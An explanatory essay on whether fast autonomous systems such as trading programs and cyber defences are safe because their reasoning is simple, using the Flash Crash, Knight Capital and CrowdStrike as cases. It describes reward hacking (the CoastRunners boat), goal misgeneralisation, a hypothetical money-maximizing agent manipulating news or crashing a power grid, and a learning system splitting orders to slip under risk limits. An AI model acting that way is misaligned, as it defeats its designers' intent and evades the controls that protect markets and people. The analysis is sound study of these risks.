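# Do split-second autonomous systems really rely on simple, bounded reasoning?

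## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

Some automated systems must act before a person could review each action. High-frequency trading programs, which open and close positions in shares or other assets within seconds or less, can respond to a price change in microseconds (millionths of a second). A missile-defence battery has seconds to classify an incoming object and fire at it. Automated cyber defences, which block connections or cut infected machines off from a network, have seconds to minutes before an intruder gets further in.

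People often argue that split-second autonomous systems carry only the ordinary risks of engineering. They reason that software this fast has no time for elaborate thought, so it must be simple, such as a rule, a threshold or a small statistical model. On this view, simple software can break but cannot come to pursue goals that nobody gave it, so that worry applies to slower systems, such as language models that work for hours on a project.

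Whether the claim is right matters because people have little chance to catch a bad decision at these speeds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives speed as one reason why keeping a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in decisions as the system makes them, is often impractical. Its example is a chat application with millions of users, which fits poorly with the reassurance that fast systems rely on simple reasoning, because chat applications run on large language models, which are not simple. A system can be too fast for people to check and still do a great deal of computing before it answers.

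Spelled out, the reassurance has four steps:

1. A short decision time allows only a little computation.
2. A little computation means simple, bounded reasoning.
3. Simple, bounded reasoning leaves little room for emergent misalignment.
4. Fast domains will stay this way.

If step 1 or step 2 fails, fast systems can be sophisticated, but that doesn't show that any of them is misaligned. A failure at step 3 would weaken the reassurance more, because even a simple system could then competently do something nobody wanted.

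Simple, fast systems can cause harm. Automated selling, for example, contributed to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. But a crash does not by itself show that any program involved was misaligned, and evidence of harm is often mistaken for evidence of misalignment.

### Terms

Decision time is the time a system has between receiving its inputs and acting. Design time is the unhurried period in which people write, train and test the system. The two can involve very different amounts of computation. In chess, for example, programmers have used an enormous calculation to work out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces on the board. A chess program can now look up the right move in a fraction of a second, with almost no computation, even if no grandmaster would find it.

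A policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. People can write a policy by hand ("if the price falls two per cent, sell") or produce a learned policy by training on data or by trial and error. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error method, in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. In distillation, developers train a small, fast model to imitate a larger, slower one. Many language models write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A system with microseconds to act has no time for that, and step 2 covers whether it needs to.

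The word "bounded" carries much of the weight in the reassurance, and it can refer to four different limits.

| Limit on | Example | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per decision | A trading program that must answer within ten microseconds | What the program is trying to achieve |
| Permitted actions | A cyber defence that can only block a connection or let it through | How much damage a wrong block does |
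| Objective | A translation program whose task ends with the sentence in front of it | How much the program knows about the world |
| Effects on the world | A game-playing program whose moves change nothing outside the game | How strange its play becomes |

In practice, a system can have some of these limits without the others. A trading program may have ten microseconds per decision and three permitted actions (buy, sell, cancel), but its objective, profit, has no natural ceiling, and its orders move prices for everyone else. Calling such a program "bounded" is therefore unclear unless we say in which respect. Here, the opposite of a bounded system is an open-ended one, which can pursue a goal by means its designers did not list in advance.

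A malfunction is a breakdown, as when a coding mistake makes a trading program send the same order a thousand times. Misalignment is the competent pursuit of something other than what the designers or users intended. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, retell a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained a program by reinforcement learning and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, expecting it to race. Without any malfunction, the program learned to loop round a small lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again for a high score. A rough way to tell the two problems apart is that a malfunctioning system usually does badly by its own measure of success as well as by its designers', whereas the boat did very well by its own.

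Emergent misalignment is misalignment that nobody built in and that arises from training or interaction. The boat is one example. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe another, in which researchers trained a program to open chests with keys in levels with many chests and few keys. In levels with few chests and many keys, the program then pursued keys as well as chests. The reward matched what the researchers wanted, but the program learned the wrong policy because collecting every key had worked in training.

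Since 2025, researchers have also used "emergent misalignment" for the finding that training a language model on one narrow bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly. "The fine-tuning result" is a less confusing name for this finding (fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works).

Finally, system-level behaviour is behaviour that appears only when many programs interact. The standard example is a price spiral in which each program's selling triggers the next program to sell, which can happen even if none of the programs is misaligned.

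### Drexler's case for bounded tasks

The best support for the reassurance comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is mostly about something else. Drexler argued that highly capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. It could consist of many services that each perform a task, some of which build new services.

Drexler was arguing against a view that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made prominent. According to this view, a system with almost any long-range goal has reason to protect itself, acquire resources and improve its own abilities, since these help with almost anything. Drexler recalled an early version from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In it, a machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery.

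Drexler answered that the argument covers only goals of indefinite scope and duration. The only goal of Google's translation system is to translate a given sentence. Acquiring resources would not help it do that and would waste effort, however much intelligence it applied. He then claimed, much more broadly, that essentially all practical tasks are or could be bounded in this way. A service has to finish its work without undue cost or delay, and so do the services that design, test and upgrade it.

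Drexler thought that optimizing a system for a bounded task, which means tuning it until it scores as well as possible, would narrow its abilities. Tuning for one job removes what another job needs, which is why a race car cannot carry a load of passengers. Abilities outside the task use computation, so an optimization process that penalizes computation will remove them. Drexler applied this to the optimized parts of an AI development system, which he said would have no spare time to think about world domination.

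This idea is attractive for split-second systems, because a ten-microsecond deadline leaves very little room for spare computation. But Drexler required that the objective be bounded in space, time and scope, and that the measure of success count both unwanted effects and resource use against the system. A trading firm's measure of success certainly counts slowness against the system, but it is much less clear whether it also counts harm to the rest of the market.

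He also gave a reason to expect that bounded services would not collude. A fixed function, a program that always maps the same input to the same output and does not change with use, cannot negotiate with another program or adapt to its purposes. This is right about fixed functions, but it does not cover a program that keeps learning, or one that its owners retrain every night on the day's trades.

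Drexler also wrote that collusion is easier when participants are few and similar, and when they make repeated decisions that everyone can observe. He was discussing question-answering systems that might join in deceiving their users, and he thought designers could easily avoid these conditions. Markets have no such designer, and trading programs interact repeatedly and receive the same prices, so later experiments on programs that learn to collude are a fair test of his view that collusion is easy to prevent.

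He expected the advantages of quick decisions to favour direct control by AI in missile guidance and financial trading. In strategy, where the stakes are higher and decisions are less urgent, he thought people could take suggestions from AI and still make the choice themselves. So he agreed that people have the most reason to give up control over individual actions in fast domains.

Of the four steps in the argument, this most supports step 3, though by a different route. The translation system is safe because its objective is limited. Drexler said explicitly that such a system could have vast knowledge of the world, and even translate at a superhuman level, without becoming dangerous. He did add that scarce computation leaves a system less room to work out perverse plans, which is close to the reassurance. But his main argument would apply equally to a slow system with a bounded task, and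 it would give no reason to think a fast system with an unbounded task is safe.

Drexler's account is, if anything, unhelpful for step 2. He insisted on separating a system's development from its use. He pointed out that developers can use far more information, computation and time to build a system than it needs to do its job. He considered this a safety advantage, because a stable product built for a specific purpose is suited to long testing before release. The separation also means that a short decision time doesn't limit how much computation went into the policy beforehand.

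He also conceded that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. He wrote that services coupled together might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and he expected perverse interactions among some sets of services to be routine. People might also deliberately build adaptive systems with open-ended goals, and he singled out "money-maximizers" as an especially difficult case.

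One of his illustrations is close to a trading system. In it, a reinforcement learning program has full access to the internet and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It could raise the value of a short position, a bet that a price will fall, by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. The danger comes from combining an unbounded objective with a wide range of permitted actions. If the program were restricted to buy and sell orders, most of the danger would disappear, though it could still manipulate prices through the orders themselves.

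### Early dissent

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) had already taken a less reassuring view of fast domains in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for handling the risks of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of things people can. They expected autonomous systems to take over any broad domain that combines high stakes, opponents and a need to act rapidly. They granted that the amount of general intelligence needed depends on the domain, but thought that fighting wars, running companies and catching fraudsters might well reward "all the intelligence they can get". Competition adds to the pressure, because those who hold back may lose to a rival that hands more control to more capable systems.

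Trading was one of their examples. Developers can improve a trading program by making it faster or by enabling it to combine more sources of knowledge. The reassurance depends on a trade-off between speed and intelligence, which often exists on a given machine with a given deadline. But over years of competition a firm will want both, and better hardware lets it have more of each.

Sotala and Yampolskiy partly accepted the reassurance as it applied to the missile defences of their own day. They described those systems as automatic rather than autonomous, since the systems carried out pre-programmed sequences in a structured setting. Operators had seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. People who review a machine's decisions also tend to trust it more than they should, a tendency the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls automation bias. Sotala and Yampolskiy disagree with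 step 4, the assumption that fast systems will stay simple.

The objection about trading has a good reply. In many trading systems, the sophisticated part only forecasts prices and has no representation of trades, money or position limits. Simple code turns the forecasts into orders, separate risk controls limit those orders, and staff who dislike the results change the model. Such a system has a bounded objective and bounded actions, however sophisticated its forecasts are.

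The weak point in this reply is that risk controls are also software. A learning system that earned more by trading in larger amounts could split one forbidden order into two that each fall just below the limit. Staff might notice and correct this, but only afterward. The reply also depends on firms keeping the forecast separate from the action, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning to place orders directly does not separate them.

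Trading came up again when readers discussed Drexler's proposal, which asks people to break a large task into parts and check that each part is acceptable. This takes time, and the delay could make an autonomous agent more tempting for some tasks. Medical research is probably not one of them, since most people would accept some months' delay for the sake of safety. High-speed trading is the obvious candidate, because programs there already trade for profit faster than anyone can supervise, and a firm that pauses for approval loses the trade to a faster competitor.

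It is hard to dispute that the need for speed gives firms an incentive to take people out of decisions. But a fast, simple program may earn a firm everything it hoped for, so the claim that firms also have an incentive to use more intelligent programs needs separate evidence.

### What would count as evidence

Step 1, that a short decision time allows little computation, can be tested by counting the operations a given machine completes before its deadline. The count will vary enormously, because a ten-second deadline is ten million times as long as a one-microsecond one. Systems in service that can fit only a few simple operations into each decision would support the step. A large neural network that reliably answers within the deadline would count against it, but only in that network's domain, so the step could easily hold for the fastest trading and fail for cyber defence.

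Whether little computation at the moment of action implies simple reasoning depends on what was computed at design time. Experiments would support the inference if they showed that policies lose the ability to follow a strategy over many moves as soon as they have no time to search ahead. Policies that act in one quick pass and still follow such strategies would count against it, since training would then have stored the results of long computation. The chess tables show that this is possible in principle, but only for a problem that people could work through completely beforehand, unlike markets or battles. A harder and more useful test is whether a fast learned policy copes with situations that its training never covered.

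Step 3 needs the most care because so much apparent evidence is irrelevant to it. Evidence against it would be a simple, fast policy that competently pursues an outcome its designers did not intend. A coding error that costs a firm a fortune shows that fast systems do harm, but not that they are misaligned. A spiral among hand-written programs also need not involve a program that pursues the wrong thing.

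The boat and the key collector fit that description. Each policy picks its next move from what is on the screen, without long deliberation. But both acted inside a video game, where the effects were bounded, and a defender can fairly answer that "little room" for misalignment never meant none. Stronger evidence against the reassurance would come from learned policies in fast roles whose unintended behaviour harms someone outside a game, or would if a firm deployed them. A long record of learned policies in such roles whose failures all turned out to be malfunctions would support the reassurance. The fine-tuning result also matters because the reassurance depends on the assumption that a system trained for a narrow job will misbehave, if at all, only within that job.

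Step 4 is a forecast, so the evidence is about trends. Continued pressure towards smaller and plainer programs would support it, as would rules that keep learned policies out of fast roles. General-purpose models moving into those roles would count against it. So would a slow, capable model setting the targets and limits that a simple, fast program then carries out. Anyone who inspected only the fast program would miss this second change, because the slower model, with plenty of time to reason, would be making the important choices.

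## The 2010 Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in less than five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within about 15 minutes. No news explained either movement. The trading programs we know most about were roughly as simple as fast programs are said to be, so the Flash Crash is a good test of how much protection simplicity gives.

### The afternoon of 6 May

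The fall centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market, or to insure against a fall, without trading the shares themselves. In May 2010 each contract was worth a little over $50,000, and it traded only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash later that year. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its account at length. By early afternoon on the day of the crash, prices were unusually volatile and liquidity, the supply of standing orders to buy and sell near the current price, was thinning. When liquidity is thin, even a modest sale can move the price a long way.

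At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) identify the company as Waddell & Reed. No trader had made a larger net change to its E-mini position in a single day that year.

High-frequency traders, ordinary investors and arbitrageurs bought the first of these E-mini contracts. The arbitrageurs, firms that profit from price differences between markets, also sold the matching shares or funds, which carried the selling pressure from the futures market into the stock market.

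The E-mini's steady decline steepened at about 2:42, and it lost nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes. High-frequency firms avoid holding large positions, so they soon tried to sell what they had bought. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, about half of all trading in those seconds, yet added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly selling the same contracts to one another, which the regulators compared to hot potato. By 2:45:28 the standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning.

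At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It checks for chain reactions among stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. If one would move the price more than six index points, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

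Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and began to rise, and the E-mini was back at its pre-crash level by 2:55, according to Aldrich and colleagues.

The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then traded at $39.51 at 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. Some sell orders had used up every serious offer to buy and reached "stub quotes", placeholder orders at absurd prices that nobody had expected to be filled.

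### A selling rule tied to volume

The fund's program followed a short rule. It aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price and however long the sale took. If we treat each minute as one step, the rule is:

sales this minute = 0.09 × total volume in the previous minute

It would stop once it had sold all 75,000 contracts.

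Tying sales to volume is normally sensible because heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy and sell, so an extra sale should barely move the price. On 6 May, however, much of the volume came from fast traders passing contracts among themselves, and few of them wanted to keep any. The program's sales prompted more of this trading, and the higher volume then raised the amount that the program tried to sell next.

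To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does. Suppose also that each contract the program sells adds eight contracts to the volume within the minute, one from the original sale and seven from resales among fast traders.

| Minute | Volume in the previous minute | Program sells 9 per cent | Volume this minute |
|---|---|---|---|
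| 1 | 10,000 | 900 | 17,200 |
| 2 | 17,200 | 1,548 | 22,384 |
| 3 | 22,384 | 2,015 | 26,120 |
| 4 | 26,120 | 2,351 | 28,808 |
| 5 | 28,808 | 2,593 | 30,744 |

By the fifth minute the program is selling almost three times as fast as it began, although nobody else wants to buy more than before. With these numbers its sales would eventually level off at about 3,200 contracts a minute, because each contract sold adds only 0.72 of a contract (9 per cent of eight) to the next minute's sales. If each contract sold added more than about eleven contracts to the volume, it would add more than one to the next minute's sales, and the selling would keep accelerating until the program finished.

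A price limit or a minimum time for the whole sale would have broken the loop. The joint report noted that the same fund had needed more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts in an earlier large program, which combined manual trading with automated trading that took account of price, time and volume. On 6 May the sale took about twenty minutes. The people who set up the sale made the decision that mattered before it began, when they chose a rule with no price limit.

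### The dispute over causes

A loop in the rule doesn't prove that the rule caused the crash. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the rest while prices were recovering. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the program had no real effect on the price because it offered contracts and waited for buyers to take them (Golub, Keane and Poon, *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, 2012). Nanex blamed a flood of quotes and delays in the data traders were receiving. Kirilenko and colleagues cite research, based on the fund's own records, which found that about half of the program's orders waited for a buyer and half sold at whatever price was available.

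Kirilenko and colleagues studied the high-frequency traders directly, using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May that identified the account on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. These accounts were very active, buying and selling all day without building up large positions. They made up about 34 per cent of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29 per cent on the day itself.

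Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, while the fund was trying to sell 75,000, so they could not have absorbed the sale. They bought at first as prices fell, then aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped further, shortly before the pause.

The main finding was that the high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour during the crash. The statistical link between price changes and their buying and selling stayed the same as on the previous three days. But their normal trading did not especially calm the market. They tended to buy in seconds when the price was rising and sell in seconds when it was falling, whereas slower market makers tended to do the opposite. An unchanged trading policy can be harmless for months and then add to a crash on the first day that buyers are scarce. The study used records of completed trades, so it could not show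 how quickly fast traders cancelled their standing orders, which also affects liquidity.

Five years later, US prosecutors put forward another cause. They charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in west London, with "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted using a program that placed blocks of sell orders, typically five at a time, slightly above the best price on offer. When that price moved, the program moved the orders within about half a second, keeping them visible but unlikely to trade. To other traders, heavy selling seemed to be coming. If the price fell in response, Sarao could buy at the lower price.

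He used the program about 14 times on 6 May. While it was running, its orders made up on average more than a fifth of all standing sell orders. The CFTC alleged in its complaint that he had "directly contributed" to the crash, as quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. He did not admit in his plea to causing it. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he had helped the government identify other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

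Aldrich and colleagues tested the allegation with records of E-mini orders, including orders that never traded. Sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only some distance from the current price. On the sample days they examined, imbalances that far from the price had little or no relationship to later price changes. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and found the regulators' original explanation, a large sale in an already unsettled market, consistent with the data. They could not rule out that some trading programs were reacting to those distant orders, because outsiders do not know how the programs worked.

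The better-supported explanation is still that the large sale started the fall and fast trading made it worse. Sarao's part matters less to the question of misalignment, because he intended the deception and his program did exactly what he wanted.

### Price spikes too fast for people

The Flash Crash lasted long enough for people to watch it. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) looked for events too fast for anyone to follow. They searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 per cent in under 1.5 seconds, in which the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction. They found 18,520 of these crashes and upward spikes, or about a dozen per trading day. For comparison, a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

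The shortest events also had a different statistical pattern. Events lasting more than about a second varied widely in size, with large ones rarer than small ones in the same regular way as in slower markets. This regularity broke down once the sample included shorter events. Johnson and colleagues interpreted the change as marking the point where people drop out and only machines trade.

Their explanation starts from the same premise as the reassurance, that programs acting in well under a second must be simple and can take little past information into account. But because the number of simple strategies is limited, many programs end up using the same ones and trade in the same direction at once.

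In the model, each trader sees only whether each of the last few price changes was up or down, and follows whichever of its strategies has done best recently. If traders look back three steps, there are 16 distinct strategies. With 1,000 traders holding two strategies each, the model's formulas give a typical imbalance between buyers and sellers of 144 to 204. If traders look back twelve steps, there are 8,192 strategies, crowding almost disappears, and the typical imbalance falls to about 30.

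The model also shows how a sudden drop can start and reverse without any news. Suppose the last three price changes were all downward, and most of the popular strategies respond to that pattern by selling. The price falls again, so the pattern repeats, and the same strategies keep selling until the traders' built-up preference for selling runs out. If the traders have built up a similar preference for buying after three rises, the price can then rebound just as abruptly.

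In this account, the danger comes from the programs' simplicity. But Johnson and colleagues inferred from the pattern of prices that the real programs were simple and crowded together, and did not observe the programs directly. Later studies found more ordinary explanations for many of the same events.

Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four especially volatile months and traced about 68 per cent to a type of order called an intermarket sweep. US rules generally stop an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is showing. A trader who uses a sweep takes over responsibility for following this rule, by simultaneously sending orders to the other exchanges for the shares offered at their best prices. The rest of the order can then be filled at worse and worse prices on one exchange, even if other exchanges have more shares available just beyond their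 best prices. In October 2008, for example, 58 trades, all but one marked as sweeps, cut Goldman Sachs's share price by 1.6 per cent in less than 0.4 seconds.

*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion from 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008. In almost 60 per cent of them, a single large order, which a person could have placed, moved the best available price by at least half a per cent. The data recorded times only to the nearest second, a serious limitation for such short events.

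Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used data from 2014 and 2021 with much finer timing. They found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event began. Events were most common just after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. and just after it closed at 4 p.m., when standing orders are scarce. They concluded that brief liquidity shortages were the main cause, and that it made little difference whether people or programs had cancelled the missing orders.

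These studies weaken the claim that most of the spikes came from programs reacting to one another. A program may well have sent the sweep or cancelled the orders that would have cushioned it. But when a price falls because one large order met an empty market, the fall is very little evidence of how any program reasons.

### Crashes without intelligence

Simulations help show how little intelligence a crash requires. In an agent-based simulation, researchers let many small programs trade in an artificial market, then study how the price moves. The most basic programs, called "zero-intelligence" traders, do not forecast or plan. They place and cancel orders at random, at rates and prices that the researchers choose to resemble real trading.

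An artificial market of this kind can still behave realistically. The standing orders form a queue at each price. Random trading uses up some orders while new ones arrive, so the price usually wanders by small amounts. If a large seller uses up buy orders faster than new ones replace them, the price drops to the next level where someone is willing to buy. This can happen without any trader panicking or even noticing the fall. When the heavy selling stops, new orders refill the queue and the price can recover.

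According to Golub and colleagues, Paddrik and colleagues built a zero-intelligence simulation of the E-mini market, checked that its prices varied like real ones, and then used it to test explanations of the Flash Crash. Aldrich and colleagues built another simulation, in which a large sale in poor conditions produced a crash without any news. The probability of a crash depended on the ratio of fast traders using up standing orders to slower investors trading on what they thought shares were worth. Once the slower investors left, prices could briefly move far from any reasonable value.

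These results show that simple behaviour can produce a crash, but not that it caused the real one. Quite different models can produce nearly the same price curve, and Aldrich and colleagues accept that theirs is only one possible explanation. Still, because traders with no reasoning at all can produce crashes, making each program simpler would not prevent them, and a crash is no evidence that the programs were sophisticated.

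### Pauses and price bands

A defender of the reassurance can accept all of this. No program on 6 May had a goal of its own. The selling program followed its formula, and the high-frequency programs traded for small profits as usual. A five-second trading pause, a very crude safeguard, was enough to stop the fall.

The point about goals is mostly right, though the selling program is closer to misalignment than it looks. The fund presumably wanted to sell without driving the price down sharply, and it used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. The program met its volume target but defeated the purpose behind it, much as the boat in CoastRunners scored points without racing. However, the boat learned a trick that its designers had not expected. The fund's program failed because of a bad instruction rather than emergent misalignment, since it discovered nothing and anyone who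 read the rule could have seen that it would keep selling at any price.

It is less certain that the pause caused the recovery. The timing fits well, since the E-mini began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that the public record of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been falling further and further behind since about the start of the crash. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the late trades began to carry a label marking them as delayed. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. The researchers had not settled whether the delays were a cause or a symptom, and thought the pause might have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

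Regulators banned stub quotes in 2010 and, from 2013, introduced price bands for individual US shares, known as "limit up-limit down". The system forbids trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes, which would rule out a one-cent trade in Accenture. The limit is 5 per cent for most large companies during most of the day, and wider for others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

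The bands have made the most extreme prices of 2010 much harder to reach, and US shares do not appear to have had such a fast market-wide fall and recovery since. But such crashes were already rare, so their absence is weaker evidence that the bands work than it may seem.

The closest thing to a repeat came on 24 August 2015, when prices plunged as trading opened. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day. Many of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and are hard to price when trading in some of those shares has stopped. The price bands prevented one-cent trades, but the halts spread some of the disruption. The bands can also malfunction, as on 3 June 2024, when a technical fault in the published bands triggered halts in up to 40 shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange's markets.

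The bands also leave smaller and faster events almost untouched, since a 0.8 per cent move is well inside a 5 per cent limit. Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 of these events in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 100 such shares in 2021. American Airlines alone had 444 on a single day in January 2021, when investors rushed to buy back shares they had bet against, but the count nearly doubled even without those. The comparison is rough because the two samples had only 81 shares in common, but it gives no sign that the events are becoming less common.

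The US share-price bands do not cover other markets, which have their own rules or none. Braun and colleagues point to October 2016, when the British pound lost almost 10 per cent against the dollar in a flash crash that the bands could not have stopped. The bands also do not protect a firm from its own faulty program, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012. Central banks still warn about automated selling that spreads from one market to another.

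### Which limits held

The selling program was bounded in computation, permitted actions and objective, so the reassurance describes it accurately in these respects. Its rule needed little more than one multiplication, it could only sell E-minis, and it would stop after selling a fixed number of contracts. The high-frequency programs fit the description less well because profit has no natural limit, but their firms kept positions small, and nothing in the trading records suggests that the programs had any other objective.

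The limit on the program's effects failed. The program could sell only one kind of contract, but it helped bring down the prices of hundreds of shares it never traded, because other firms' programs linked the markets. The fund's rule did not take price into account, so a collapse did not count against the program, as Drexler's condition on unwanted effects would require. Price bands impose part of this missing limit from outside, without making any trading program simpler or slower.

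## Knight Capital in 2012 and CrowdStrike in 2024

The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were caused by faulty software, whereas in the earlier Flash Crash most programs worked as their owners intended but the market could not absorb their orders. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program cost Knight Capital, a US firm that traded shares for itself and its customers, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, the faulty part did very simple work, but the program around it had wide authority.

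### How Knight's router lost count

Knight handled about 10 per cent of all trading in listed US shares. The best account of its failure is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The failure began in SMARS, a router that took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues until it had filled the parent.

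In the summer of 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. They also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to each order. Setting it to "yes" had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code. Reusing the flag was safe only if Knight removed the old code from every server.

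Power Peg had originally kept a running count of the shares it had traded. In outline, its rule was:

while shares filled < shares ordered, send another child order

In 2005 Knight moved the counting function earlier in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the count, Power Peg would in effect treat every order as unfilled, however many shares it had already traded. The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on.

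Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

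The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so other investors also traded at distorted prices. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

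### Unread warnings and an unconnected limit

Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before trading opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them that morning.

Knight also had a position limit, a ceiling on how much a trading account may hold. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it did not stop any orders. The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

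A person watching a screen could have been of little use, as a rough calculation shows. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in the first second. Even if someone had noticed, understood and stopped the problem within one minute, Knight would still have held about $150 million of positions.

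Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where these came from because the account held trades from several sources. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, the team removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused orders on those servers to activate Power Peg as well.

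### Why CrowdStrike updated every customer at once

CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a program that organisations install on their computers to detect and block attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there the sensor can detect when programs start and files change, and can block malicious ones. Attackers often try to disable security software, and running in the kernel makes this harder. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary application usually closes only that application.

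CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The first kind delivered new versions of the sensor's code. The company installed these on its own computers, then on those of early adopters, and then offered them to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second kind, "Rapid Response Content", consisted of patterns of suspicious behaviour for the existing code to look for.

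CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told a congressional hearing in September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 of these pattern updates a day (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). Each went to all customers in one session.

The company had this second channel for speed. Meyers said that threats sometimes change minute by minute, and a pattern that spends days in a staged release protects few customers in the meantime. The more immediate reason he gave for the missing stages was that the company classed the patterns as configuration information rather than code. That label made a fast release easier to justify, but a mistake in the data could still crash the code that read it.

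The time pressure here was largely on designing new patterns. The sensor has to judge each event as it happens, but nobody has to write and release a new pattern that quickly. Even so, a security company racing against attackers gives up some of the long testing before release that Drexler counted as a safety advantage.

### The missing twenty-first value

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could look for attacks that use "named pipes", which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of the new patterns listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them, and none of the company's checks compared the two numbers.

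The mismatch had no effect at first because every named-pipe pattern that CrowdStrike released before July had a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor did not need to read that field.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a detection rule that required a specific match on the twenty-first input, but the sensor's list held only twenty. When Windows next notified the sensor about a named pipe, the sensor read past the end of the list and treated what it found there as the address of a piece of text. The address did not point to valid memory, so Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read from it.

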